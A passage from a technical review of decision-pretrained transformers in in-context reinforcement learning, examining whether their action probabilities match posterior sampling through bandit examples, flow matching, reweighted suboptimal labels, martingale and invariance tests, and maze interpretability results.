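A limit of this kind helps only if the prediction error shrinks as the agent gathers evidence. Wang and colleagues show that under squared-error loss it may never shrink. In their example, a seller faces one of two equally likely markets. At price $p$, average demand is $2-p$ in the first market and $(4-p)/5$ in the second, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The best prices are 1 and 2, respectively.

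The posterior mean of the best price is 1.5, and average demand at that price is 0.5 in both markets, so sales don't help the seller tell which market it is in. The posterior probability of each market stays at one half, and the seller charges 1.5 forever, losing 0.25 per round in the first market or 0.05 in the second. The network has reached the lowest possible squared error on its labels, but its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

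Posterior sampling would charge either 1 or 2. At both prices, average demand differs between the markets by 0.4, so every round is informative. After 100 rounds, the odds favor the true market by about 3,000 to 1 in the median run.

An agent that always chooses the posterior median of the arm numbers can also get stuck. In the bandit with environments A and B, whose arms are numbered 1 and 2, it makes the same mistake as the greedy agent.

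Wang and colleagues saw no such stagnation in their experiments. They suggest that the networks' small errors act as exploration. At a price of 1.6, for instance, average demand differs between the markets by 0.08, so the posterior starts to move. The average price then moves away from 1.5 as well, and sales become more informative. They prove a regret bound along these lines for $k$ possible environments. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is

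$$\Delta_{\text{exploit}}\,T + \frac{\log k}{\Delta_{\text{explore}}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{exploit}}$ limits the reward lost to the errors in each round, and $\Delta_{\text{explore}}$ is the least information a round provides for distinguishing the true environment from another. The bound assumes that every round provides some of this information, which the paper describes as a large simplification.

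### Trained networks against exact posteriors

Wang and colleagues compared trained networks with these ideals using only four possible environments, the same four in training and testing. With so few environments, a program can apply Bayes' rule directly and then average the four optimal actions, sample one of them or take their median. The networks were 12-layer transformers, and each test result was an average over 100 runs of 100 rounds.

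On bandits with 20 arms, the transformer had lower regret than posterior sampling, which chose worse arms in the early rounds. On linear bandits with two-dimensional actions, it had lower regret than posterior averaging, whose actions approached the optimum more slowly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the transformer learned a new decision rule with better short-term regret than the exact posterior methods. They describe this rule as potentially greedier than sampling while exploring more than averaging.

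The two halves of that conclusion come from different problems and differently trained networks. The bandit result is consistent with the idea that posterior sampling is a poor target for short runs with few environments, but doesn't show it. In these bandits, an arm's average reward typically differs between two environments by about three times the standard deviation of the noise. A single pull therefore often rules out several environments, which leaves little use for further random exploration.

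The bandit result is also inconsistent with a network that minimized cross-entropy perfectly and sampled from its output, because that network would have the same expected regret as posterior sampling. Either the fit was imperfect or the agent didn't sample. Wang and colleagues don't state how the agent chose an arm in this test. If it took the most likely arm, it would be greedier than posterior sampling even with correct probabilities.

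The linear bandit experiment lacks the natural baseline, the posterior median. The network was trained on absolute error, which the posterior median minimizes in expectation, so the network's advantage over averaging may only show that the median does better than the mean.

The baselines may also contain an error. The printed formula for the posterior with Gaussian noise lacks the usual factor of one half in the exponent, which has the same effect as counting every reward twice. An observation that should multiply the odds of an environment by 4 would multiply them by 16. This may only be a misprint, but if the code had the same error, the baselines were overconfident and not exact.

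Wang and colleagues also compared individual decisions, 10,000 per problem. The transformers' actions were close to the ideal ones but not identical, and the differences grew with the number of possible environments. For bandits, they measured the difference in reward between the transformer's arm and the ideal one. Like regret, this measure is weak evidence about whether the output probabilities were right.

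### Contexts that the model generates itself

A deployed model acts on contexts produced by its own choices, but its training contexts came from some other rule. To reduce this mismatch, Lin and colleagues suggested adding trajectories from the target algorithm, which for a DPT is Thompson sampling, to the training data. Wang and colleagues instead add trajectories from the partly trained model.

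Their training runs for 130 iterations. For the first 50, all contexts come from a fixed rule. After that, the current model generates two thirds of them in newly drawn environments, and each context is still labeled with the true optimal action. The data change as the model changes, but the ideal output for a compliant context stays the same because it doesn't depend on how the context was generated.

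On every problem tested, models that trained partly on their own contexts had lower test regret at every iteration after the 50th than models that never did. This also held for Lee and colleagues' DPT architecture on bandits with 20 arms. The share of self-generated contexts mattered little, except that performance fell when it was only 10 percent.

The fixed rule makes the results harder to interpret because it isn't compliant. It takes the optimal action and adds random noise, but adds it less often in later rounds. In the bandit version, each of the first four pulls is one or two arm numbers away from the best arm. If the first pull is arm 10, the best arm must be 8, 9, 11 or 12, whatever reward arm 10 returned. By round 100, the rule pulls the best arm four times in five.

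A network that fits these contexts exactly would treat the choice of arms as evidence, which posterior sampling doesn't do. Self-generated contexts are compliant, so they reduce the problem, but the fixed rule still supplies a third of the contexts in the mixed phase. The ideal network for this training therefore isn't quite the posterior sampler used as the baseline. When Wang and colleagues used UCB, which is compliant, as the fixed rule, final performance was similar. The leak therefore probably didn't drive the regret results, though it could still have changed the action probabilities.

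### Flow matching and Vintix II

Cross-entropy over a list of actions can't be used directly in continuous control, where there are infinitely many actions. One common substitute is a network that outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian. In the example with 0 and 1, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49. About 38 percent of its draws fall between 0.25 and 0.75, more than 0.25 away from either correct answer.

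Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, use flow matching instead. Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into samples from a desired distribution by moving each noise value along a path. Training has four steps:

1. Draw a starting point $x_0$ from a standard Gaussian.
2. Pick a random time $t$ between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the point $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,a^*$ on the straight line from $x_0$ to the label $a^*$.
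4. Train the network to predict the line's velocity, $a^* - x_0$, from $x_t$, $t$ and the transformer's summary of the context and query.

To choose an action, the agent draws a new starting point, follows the predicted velocities in small steps from $t=0$ to $t=1$, and uses the end point as the action.

The loss is a squared error, which might seem to bring back the posterior mean. But the network averages velocities at one point on the way, not final actions. With a perfect fit, the velocity at $x_t$ is

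$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a^* \mid x_t, D, s_{\text{query}}] - x_t}{1-t}.$$

At the start, the position gives no information about the label, so in the example every point heads towards 0.4. Later, the position shows which label is more likely. At $t = 0.8$, a point at 0.8 almost certainly belongs to a line that ends at 1, so it continues towards 1. Starting points below about 0.25 end at 0, and the others end at 1. A standard Gaussian draw is below 0.25 with probability 0.6, so the agent again picks 0 six times in ten.

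With enough data and accurate integration, a model trained with flow matching samples from the distribution of labels given the context, as a model trained with cross-entropy does for discrete actions. In this sense, flow matching preserves the posterior-sampling interpretation, as Polubarov and colleagues claim. The noise enters after the transformer, so the transformer's activations still don't determine which action the agent will take.

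Polubarov and colleagues trained a transformer with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks from 10 domains, including robot control, driving and the heating and cooling of buildings, and held out another 46 tasks. A score of 0 percent matches random play, and 100 percent matches the demonstrator, an agent trained separately for the task. Given 2,500 steps of demonstrations, the model scored 102 percent on held-out driving tasks, 100 percent on ControlGym (a set of control problems for physical systems), and 92 and 78 percent in two building-energy domains. On five unseen robot-arm tasks, its return was 8.2 percent higher than that of REGENT, an agent that retrieves demonstrations as it acts.

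The model did about as well without any starting context as with demonstrations in eight of the ten domains. Without context, it did worse on the robot-arm tasks and on tasks with two robotic hands, where the held-out tasks are new manipulation problems. In several other domains, the held-out tasks are variations on training tasks, such as a walking robot under gravity 10 percent stronger or weaker. A good general policy may need little inference to handle those, so high scores there are evidence of useful generalization but not of a correct posterior.

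Polubarov and colleagues also checked the interpretation itself. They fixed a query, gave the model 0, 10, 100 or 500 steps of demonstrations, and drew 100 actions each time. The actions became more concentrated as the context grew, which they call consistent with posterior sampling. However, they had no exact posterior for comparison, and an overconfident model would pass the same check. In the A and B bandit, a model that counted every reward twice would give arm 1 a probability of 0.94 after one success instead of 0.8, and its actions would still become more concentrated as successes accumulated.

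Imitation would also produce this narrowing. A model that copies the demonstrator becomes more certain as it sees more of the demonstrator's actions, even if it ignores the rewards. Polubarov and colleagues' training encourages such copying, because the contexts come from demonstrators with varying amounts of noise added to their actions. These contexts aren't compliant, so Lee and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. Polubarov and colleagues describe the results with demonstrations as in-context imitation and say that the model's ability to explore at test time remains limited. This could be partly because the model treats its own actions as a demonstrator's.

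### Labels from an imperfect policy

The demonstrators in Vintix II are good but not necessarily optimal, which changes what even a perfect fit would learn. Let $\pi_e(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the labeling policy chooses action $a$ in environment $e$. If the label depends on the context only through the environment, the argument for cross-entropy gives

$$M_\theta(a \mid s, D) = \sum_e P(e \mid D)\,\pi_e(a \mid s).$$

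The model's output is the posterior average of the labeling policy. It equals the action posterior only when that policy is optimal in every environment. Lin and colleagues' approximate DPT uses labels estimated from the trajectory, and errors in those labels also carry over to the model.

Suppose the labeler in the A and B bandit picks the better arm nine times in ten. After one success on arm 1, the ideal output for arm 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 instead of 0.8. The output never goes above 0.9 however much evidence arrives, so an agent that samples from it keeps pulling the worse arm one time in ten and loses an average of 0.03 reward per round.

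Taking the most likely action would fix this, because the labeler picks the better arm more than half the time in both environments. It would not help if the labeler chose arm 1 six times in ten in environment B, where arm 2 is better. The model would then assign a higher probability to arm 1 in B, even when the context left no doubt that the environment was B.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*. Their method, the Decision Importance Transformer, has no optimal labels at all. It uses the actions in recorded trajectories as labels and gives better actions more weight in the loss:

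$$-\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\log M_\theta(a \mid s, D).$$

The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the extra reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ before following the recorded policy, compared with following that policy immediately. The setting $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights favor good actions. Two other transformers estimate the advantage from the returns in each trajectory, because the data has no labels showing which trajectories share an environment.

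If the environment is known, the ideal solution is the recorded policy multiplied by the weight and rescaled to sum to one. In environment A, a policy that pulls both arms equally often earns 0.65 on average, so the advantages of the two arms are 0.15 and −0.15. The reweighted policy pulls the better arm with probability 0.57 when $\eta = 1$, the value Dong and colleagues used throughout, and 0.95 when $\eta = 0.1$. After one success on arm 1, averaging over environments A and B gives arm 1 a probability of 0.54 when $\eta = 1$ and 0.77 when $\eta = 0.1$, compared with 0.8 under Thompson sampling. The reweighted model gets closer to the action posterior as $\eta$ shrinks but doesn't generally equal it.

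These averages assume that the context excludes the labeled step. In Dong and colleagues' loss, the context is the whole trajectory, so it includes the label. A network could lower its loss partly by looking up what the recorded agent did, without inferring the environment.

On linear bandits with 20 arms, the method had lower online regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, and slightly higher regret than a DPT trained with optimal labels. In Dark Room, where the average reward in the training trajectories was less than 30 percent of the optimal, the method began below the DPT and algorithm distillation but soon overtook both. Without the weights, the same model is trained only to imitate the recorded policies, and it did poorly. That comparison supports the reweighting, but none of the tests compares the model's action probabilities with a posterior.

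Dong and colleagues note that the recorded policies must already earn reasonable rewards. The weights can't favour an action that the recorded policy never takes. An advantage also assumes that the recorded policy chooses every action after the current step. In Dark Room, a step towards the goal adds little expected reward if random movement follows it, so weights computed from random trajectories barely distinguish good actions from bad ones.

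## The 2026 statistical tests of posterior-sampling behaviour

Regret and narrowing action distributions are only indirect evidence about whether a DPT's probabilities match a posterior. Chen and colleagues tested the probabilities directly. They trained DPTs on three kinds of bandit and checked two properties that every posterior sampler's action probabilities must have. Neither check requires an exact posterior for comparison.

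### Two conditions on the action probabilities

Their definition of a posterior sampler is broad. A model qualifies if some prior over environments, together with some fixed rule $\mathcal{K}$ for acting in a known environment, reproduces its action probabilities in every context:

$$\pi(a \mid D) = \sum_e \mathcal{K}(a \mid e)\,P(e \mid D).$$

For Thompson sampling, $\mathcal{K}$ always picks the best arm. The definition also covers a model that imitates an imperfect expert. Unlike the theorem of Lee and colleagues, it doesn't require the prior to be the training distribution, so a model with a coherent but mistaken prior would still qualify.

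*Sufficient-statistic invariance* is the condition that two contexts with the same sufficient statistic produce the same action probabilities. In bandits with 0-or-1 rewards, or with Gaussian rewards of known noise, the statistic consists of each arm's pull count and reward sum. An arm that paid 0.2 and 0.8 must therefore count the same as one that paid 0.5 twice, and the order of the pulls must not matter. In linear bandits, the statistic is

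$$V = \sum_t x_t x_t^\top, \qquad b = \sum_t x_t r_t,$$

where $x_t$ holds the features of the arm pulled in round $t$. With two features, that is only five numbers, however many arms there are.

The claim about order requires only that each reward depend on the arm and the environment, not on earlier rounds. The claim about 0.2 and 0.8 also requires a suitable reward distribution. If the noise level were unknown, the spread of the payouts would be evidence about it, and a Bayesian could rightly treat the two arms differently.

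The *martingale property* is the condition

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(a \mid D_{n+m}) \mid D_n\right] = \pi(a \mid D_n),$$

where the average is over $m$ further rounds generated from the model's own predictions. The labels in approximate DPT relied on the same fact: in the bandit with environments A and B, the probability of A after one success on arm 1 is 0.8, and after a second pull it is still 0.8 on average. A Bayesian who expected the belief to rise on average would already hold the higher belief.

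The property holds for any way of choosing arms that depends only on the history, provided the generated rewards follow the pulled arm's reward distribution averaged over the environment posterior.

A model can satisfy invariance and still violate the martingale property. For example, a model that counts every reward twice is overconfident, but it satisfies invariance because its output depends only on the counts and sums. After one success on arm 1, it assigns probability 0.94 to A and probability 0.76 to another pull succeeding. A success would then raise the probability of A to nearly 1, and a failure would lower it to 0.5. The weighted average of these is 0.88, but the martingale property requires it to equal the current 0.94.

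### Three models and two tests

An ordinary DPT predicts only actions, so it can't generate the rewards that the martingale test needs. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants with a second output for rewards. DPT′ learns to predict the optimal action and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in a recorded trajectory.

GDPT learned from Thompson sampling trajectories. The other two models learned from random pulls in the five-armed Gaussian and Bernoulli (0-or-1 reward) bandits, and from Thompson sampling in the ten-armed linear bandits. The networks were the same size as those of Lee and colleagues, but each token also carried a learned encoding of its position, which gives the network a direct way to respond to the order of the tokens.

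For the invariance test, the researchers drew 5,000 environments with one context each and made an altered copy of every context. *Sorting* rearranges the pulls from the lowest reward to the highest. *Replacement* keeps the sequence of arms but gives each arm new rewards, equal to its old average plus random noise that sums to zero. Both leave each arm's pull count and total reward unchanged. Replacement doesn't work for Bernoulli bandits because their rewards must be 0 or 1.

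For each arm, the test then takes the difference between the model's probabilities on the original and altered contexts, and checks whether these differences average to zero over the 5,000 contexts. Random shuffling would not work as the alteration, because a shuffled copy of a randomly collected context has the same distribution as the original. The averages would therefore agree for any network, even one that was highly sensitive to order.

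The martingale test starts from one fixed context. The model generates 5,000 continuations, each between 50 and 450 pulls long, and the test compares the average of the model's final action probabilities with its initial ones.

Both tests use Hotelling's $T^2$, which extends the familiar t-test to several quantities at once. The differences for all $K$ arms sum to zero, so one arm is redundant and the test drops it. With $N$ samples, $\bar Z$ for the average of the remaining differences and $\Sigma$ for their covariance matrix,

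$$T^2 = N\,\bar Z^\top \Sigma^{-1} \bar Z.$$

If the true average is zero, $T^2$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. The researchers rejected this hypothesis when the p-value was below 0.05.

Each of the three models failed all 56 of its invariance tests. The contexts in these tests had 50 to 500 pulls (25 to 200 in linear bandits) and were either ready-made or collected by the model itself. DPT′ also failed all 80 martingale tests. GDPT failed 78 of 80, and both exceptions were in Bernoulli bandits with contexts that GDPT had collected. One started from 50 pulls and added 100 (p = 0.099), and the other started from 100 and added 400 (p = 0.094).

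These failures barely showed in the models' performance. In Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed Thompson sampling's, and DPT′ did about as well as Thompson sampling when it chose an arm from a ready-made context.

### How large the deviations are

Many of the p-values are below $10^{-300}$. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the average difference were exactly zero, and with 5,000 samples even a slight difference is very surprising. A measure that doesn't grow with the number of samples is

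$$d = \sqrt{T^2/N}.$$

Here $d$ is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, measured in the combination of arms where this ratio is largest. With five arms and $d = 0.1$, the p-value is 0.91 for 100 samples and about $4 \times 10^{-10}$ for 5,000.

Chen and colleagues don't report $d$, but it can be worked out from their p-values. For the invariance tests, the ranges are as follows.

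| Model | Gaussian | Bernoulli | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 0.32 to above 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.44 | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| DPT′ | 0.13 to above 0.52 | 0.32 to 0.48 | 0.12 to 0.32 |
| GDPT | 0.20 to above 0.52 | 0.13 to 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.32 |

Most of these shifts are clear but smaller than the variation between contexts. However, $d$ doesn't measure how far the probabilities moved. If sorting changed an arm's probability by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004, $d$ would be 0.5, but the change would hardly affect behaviour. A change of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4 would give the same $d$.

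The *total variation distance* is a more direct measure. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. For example, it is 0.05 if one model assigns probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 to two arms and another assigns 0.75 and 0.25. Chen and colleagues plot this distance between each model and Thompson sampling and note that it stays positive for DPT′ and GDPT in Gaussian bandits even where performance is similar. They give no values in the text or tables.

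A positive distance is also hard to interpret, because this baseline may use the same mismatched Gaussian prior as Lee and colleagues' baseline. If it does, even a perfect fit would leave some distance.

Small errors barely raise the training loss, so training does little to remove them. After one success on arm 1, for example, an output of 0.75 instead of 0.80 raises the loss by only 0.007. The theorem assumes an exact fit, which rules out even that error, so a network that approximates posterior sampling well can fail a test of exact equality. A test of approximate posterior sampling would set a tolerance in advance, such as a total variation distance of 0.05, and check whether the deviation exceeds it.

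Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, propose measuring order sensitivity by its cost in log loss. Let $b$ be the correct Bayesian prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction when it reads the context in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its predictions over orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J,$$

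where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The term $J$ is the average extra loss from reading the context in one order instead of averaging over many, and it is zero if order makes no difference. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) derives a similar split, into the loss of a predictor that ignores order and an "exchangeability gap".

Chlon and colleagues measured how much order sensitivity affects loss in practice by training small transformers to predict the next symbol in random sequences of 0s and 1s. Over 200 symbols, the loss for predictions averaged over orders was about 0.002 bits per symbol higher than that of a standard Bayesian predictor. For the worst order they sampled, it was between 0.005 and 0.010 bits higher. The networks were therefore sensitive to order, but the effect on their loss was tiny. These numbers don't transfer to DPTs because the networks were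 predicting observations, but the same calculation would work for a DPT wherever the exact action posterior is available.

### Unusual contexts and errors that cancel

Both alterations produce contexts that almost never occur in a DPT's training data. If 50 pulls are in random order, their rewards are sorted about once in $3 \times 10^{64}$ contexts. Sorting also puts most of the worst arm's pulls near the beginning and most of the best arm's near the end, which could easily affect the output of a network with learned position encodings.

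Replacement raises the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.3 in training to 0.58, because the new noise is uniform between −1 and 1. After 100 pulls of one arm in training, the observed standard deviation would nearly always be between 0.24 and 0.36. An ideal network would treat the noise level as fixed and ignore the extra spread, but a real network has had almost no training examples from which to learn to do this.

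These contexts are still valid tests of the theorem, because it covers every context with nonzero probability density in training, including these, but they are less informative about the model's behaviour on ordinary contexts. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 would have made the replacement test fairer. For sorting, an alternative is to shuffle each context at random and average the total variation distance between the two outputs. Distances can't be negative, so they wouldn't cancel as signed differences do.

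Cancellation is also a problem for the published tests. In the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits, all arms have the same prior and the random policy treats them alike. If a network also treats them alike, so that renumbering the arms only renumbers its outputs, its average probability for each of the five arms is exactly 0.2 both before and after sorting. It would pass even if sorting changed its probabilities by 0.3 in every context, because the increases and decreases for each arm would cancel.

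So a rejection in these bandits means that the network treats some arm numbers differently from others, and that sorting or replacement changes this bias. The size of the bias doesn't indicate how much the output changes in a typical context, which could be much more. This argument doesn't apply to linear bandits, because their arms have different features.

Nor does a failure rule out an internal posterior, since a network that computes one from slightly distorted counts could fail too.

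### Why an exact Bayesian would fail the DPT′ test

The martingale property holds only if the generated rewards come from the posterior predictive distribution, which averages over the environment posterior. Chen and colleagues state that DPT′ can generate continuations from this distribution. But DPT′ learns an arm's rewards from examples in which that arm is optimal. An ideal DPT′ therefore generates rewards as if the arm were the best one, and these are usually too high on average.

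The bandit with environments A and B shows the effect, though the following calculation is not in the paper. Arm 1 is best in A, where it succeeds with probability 0.8, and arm 2 is best in B, where it succeeds with probability 0.5. With equal priors, an ideal DPT′ draws each arm half the time.

If it draws arm 1, it generates a success with probability 0.8, since arm 1 is optimal only in A. A success raises the probability of A to 0.8 and a failure lowers it to 0.2, for an average of

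$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

If it draws arm 2, the reward carries no information and the belief stays at 0.5. The expected belief after one generated step is therefore

$$0.5 \times 0.68 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.59.$$

With the correct predictive distribution, arm 1 would succeed half the time and the expected belief would stay at 0.5. Under DPT′'s procedure, the expected belief is 0.66 after two steps and approaches 1 as the continuation grows. The model fails the test badly even though everything in this example except the generated rewards is exactly Bayesian.

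The calculation assumes that the reward output depends on the drawn arm, which the paper doesn't specify. If the output ignores the arm, every generated reward comes from the same mixture of 0.8 and 0.5, and the expected belief after one step is 0.545. The expected belief drifts in both cases, so DPT′'s 80 failures aren't evidence against posterior sampling.

GDPT avoids this problem because it learns from the rewards of both the good and bad arms that Thompson sampling pulled. This again requires the reward output to depend on the drawn arm. If the arm and reward outputs were independent given the context, an ideal GDPT would also drift, though less. After one success on arm 1 in the small bandit, its expected belief in A would fall from 0.80 to 0.79.

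Gaussian bandits may involve a further mismatch. If the Thompson sampling in GDPT's training data used a Gaussian prior, an ideal GDPT would choose arms according to that prior but predict rewards according to the uniform one. The effect should be small after 50 pulls, but a test with 5,000 samples can detect small effects.

The Bernoulli tests have no such mismatch, since the sampler's prior and the true prior are both uniform. For starting contexts of 50 pulls, $d$ is between 0.04 and 0.07 in all ten tests, so the average drift in GDPT's belief is a small fraction of the usual variation between continuations. GDPT therefore comes close to satisfying the martingale property, although it formally failed nine of the ten tests. Five of the ten used contexts GDPT had collected. Their p-values ranged from 0.013 to 0.099, and none would count as a rejection after a standard correction for running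 15 such tests.

From 200 pulls onwards, GDPT's Bernoulli failures are much clearer, with p-values of at most $10^{-23}$. A longer context usually leaves less uncertainty, so an ideal belief would barely change. The differences then have a small standard deviation, so even a tiny bias can produce a large $d$. Each combination of bandit and collection method also used only one starting context, so the results don't show how common failures are across contexts.

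The martingale property could also be tested on the ordinary DPT with a different procedure. In the Bernoulli bandits, an arm with $s$ successes in $n$ pulls succeeds on its next pull with probability $(s+1)/(n+2)$ under the training prior. The DPT could choose the arms while a researcher samples the rewards using this formula. An ideal DPT would pass this test, and it would not need to output rewards.

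Other work builds a posterior sampler from correctly generated rewards. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) uses a model that predicts the rewards of every arm, not only the best one. The model fills in every reward the agent has not observed. The agent then acts as if the completed record were true, so the generated rewards take the place of the sampled environment. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) bounds the gap between this procedure and true posterior sampling by a term that depends on the model's excess prediction loss.

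### The original test on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) introduced the use of the martingale property to test trained networks in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They gave language models a list of random observations, such as 50 zeros and ones, and let the models continue it. If a model is Bayesian, every observation it generates has the same expected value given the original list.

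The models included Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Given 50 zeros and ones, most of them satisfied the property over continuations of 25 observations, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more common over continuations of 100. Given 100 Gaussian observations, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property within the next 50. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

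They also discussed how far an approximately Bayesian model should be allowed to deviate from exact Bayesian behaviour. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each generated step, it goes wrong at least once in 22 percent of 25-step continuations but in 99 percent of 450-step ones. Falck and colleagues therefore kept their continuations short and made the tests robust to outliers. Chen and colleagues used continuations of at least 50 steps, and often several hundred.

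Falck and colleagues also ran a reference Bayesian model through the same sampling procedure and checked whether the language model's result fell within the range of the Bayesian model's results. The DPT study lacks this control. Running an exact posterior sampler through the DPT′ procedure would have revealed the drift in the generated rewards.

To test uncertainty, Falck and colleagues estimated the underlying success rate from each continuation and measured how much these estimates varied. For a Bayesian, this variation shrinks at a known rate as observations increase. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few observations. A similar test could check whether GDPT is overconfident about its arms, which its failures on the martingale tests don't show.

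The language-model results are not direct evidence about DPTs. A language model must infer from the prompt that the observations are independent draws, whereas a DPT is trained only on such data. Chlon and colleagues accept that language models aren't exactly Bayesian but dispute how much this matters. After 256 zeros and ones, the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models, mixed with 1 percent of uniform guessing, had a log loss only 0.020 and 0.011 bits higher than the Bayesian reference.

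They also compared the models with a predictor that uses the observed frequencies. After four observations, the order-averaged predictions were clearly closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the frequency-based ones. After 256, the Bayesian and frequency-based predictions were almost the same, so a model that closely matched one also matched the other. Tests of DPTs on long contexts have the same problem, because many methods agree on the best arm there. The shortest contexts in the DPT study had 25 pulls in linear bandits and 50 in the others, so the study leaves out the early rounds, when Thompson sampling's probabilities are most spread out.

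### Architectures that ignore order

Chen and colleagues also checked whether sensitivity to the order of the context explained the failures. They removed the position encodings, let every token attend to every other, and averaged the final vectors before the output, so that the network gives the same answer for any order. They trained a DPT and a DPT′ this way on Gaussian bandits. GDPT can't use this design, because letting its tokens attend to later ones would reveal the answers they are supposed to predict.

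Sorting now made no difference, as the design guarantees, but both models still failed every replacement test, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test. Chen and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to order isn't the main cause of the violations.

The replacement results support this only in part. On contexts that the DPT collected itself, $d$ fell from above 0.52 at every length to between 0.21 and 0.29. Order could matter in this test because a network that gives later pulls more weight will react when replacement moves a high reward from an early pull to a late one. For DPT′, however, $d$ was above 0.52 at every length with the new design and at least as high as before in nearly every case. The martingale failures provide no evidence on this point, since DPT′ still generates rewards as if each arm were the best.

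Even with correctly generated rewards, ignoring the order of observations wouldn't guarantee the martingale property. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, using a sequence of zeros and ones. The model gives 0 a probability of 1/3 for the first observation and for the second, whatever the first was. For the third, the probability of 0 is the average of the first two observations. Swapping those two doesn't change their average, so the model ignores order.

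Now suppose the first observation is 1. The model gives 0 a probability of 1/3 for the second observation. For the third, the probability of 0 is 1 if the second is also 1, and 1/2 if it is 0. The average is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{6},$$

so the expected prediction jumps from 1/3 to 5/6 although the model has learned nothing new. The error is in how the predictions at different lengths fit together, which an architecture that only ignores order doesn't constrain.

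Mittal, Li and colleagues found no practical advantage in enforcing order invariance either. They trained two kinds of transformer to predict noisy values of random functions, one with an attention pattern that ignores the order of the examples and one with ordinary attention to earlier tokens. On sequences as long as those in training, the two did about equally well. On longer sequences, ordinary attention had roughly 10 percent lower loss, and it needed up to 20 percent less training. It also takes less compute to run, because the order-free network must recompute its vectors for the whole context whenever a new observation arrives.

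Another approach corrects the predictions after training. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) averages a language model's predictions over several orders of the context and discards generated data that push those predictions too far from Bayesian behaviour. Averaging a DPT's outputs over random orders would also make them depend less on order, but it would require one run of the network per order. It would not correct errors that are the same in every order, such as overconfidence.

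Consistency between context lengths then has to come from training. *Flow Matching Neural Processes* (2025) argues this for a network whose design ignores order but doesn't guarantee consistency. Each training example is a random split of data from one underlying function, so a network that fitted every split perfectly would also make consistent predictions. A DPT's loss works similarly, because every prefix of a context has the same optimal-action label and the ideal outputs at all lengths come from one posterior. How closely a trained DPT satisfies the martingale property therefore depends on how well it has fitted each length.

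## What was found inside decision-pretrained transformers that navigate mazes

A DPT's activations could encode a usable belief about its environment even if its action probabilities failed every test, so claims about the activations need separate evidence. As of October 2026, only one published work appears to provide such evidence. In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained DPTs to find rewards in small mazes and then examined the networks' internal vectors and attention.

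Fang and Rajan's question came from neuroscience. Animals can find their way around a new place after very little experience, which is hard to explain with algorithms that improve their estimates in small steps. Fang and Rajan wanted to know which learning algorithm a transformer develops when it has to adapt as quickly. They didn't set out to test posterior sampling, so we have to infer what their results imply for it from the quantities they measured.

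### The mazes and the training

The two sets of environments were 5 × 5 gridworlds with a reward in one cell and tree mazes with seven levels, in which every corridor forks until the bottom level. Each maze has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 states.

In Dark Room the agent is given its coordinates, but in these mazes it receives a sensory code for each state, a list of numbers that doesn't reveal where the state is. The held-out environments had new codes, so the model has to work out from the context which codes belong to neighbouring states. An environment consists of a goal and an assignment of codes to places, and both are unknown at the start.

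The networks had three layers and used vectors of 512 numbers. The contexts were offline, meaning they were recorded in advance rather than gathered by the model. Fang and Rajan chose the most likely action in the gridworld and sampled actions from the softmax output in the tree maze.

Two details of the training differ from Lee and colleagues' DPT and affect what the network can compute. One is that the query state comes after the context instead of before it. Tokens normally attend only to earlier tokens, so the context tokens can't use the query, and anything they compute must be useful for queries in general. In Lee and colleagues' design, every context token could in principle prepare an answer for the specific query state.

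In the maze models, the loss also applies only to the output at the query. Lee and colleagues' loss includes a prediction after every interaction, so each context token's final vector has to produce action probabilities. Without that requirement, the context tokens' vectors can hold whatever helps the query later, which may encourage the network to store intermediate results in them. A bandit DPT trained in the original way might organize its computation differently.

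Fang and Rajan kept the best of five training runs, each with different random starting values. Their findings describe a well-performing network for each kind of maze, and a less successful run may have learned a different method.

### Position, direction and shortcuts in the gridworld

As the context grew, the network's representations of the cells came to mirror the geometry of the room, with nearby cells having similar vectors, even though the codes of a new room contained no information about its layout. Fang and Rajan also found that the network represented corresponding places in similar ways across rooms with different codes.

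By the second layer, a linear decoder could recover both the agent's position and the angle to the goal. The angle largely determines which way to move, so it is close to what the model has to output. The position is more interesting because the correct output doesn't reveal it. If the context contains both the query cell and the goal, the displacement between them is enough to choose a move, wherever the cell is in the room.

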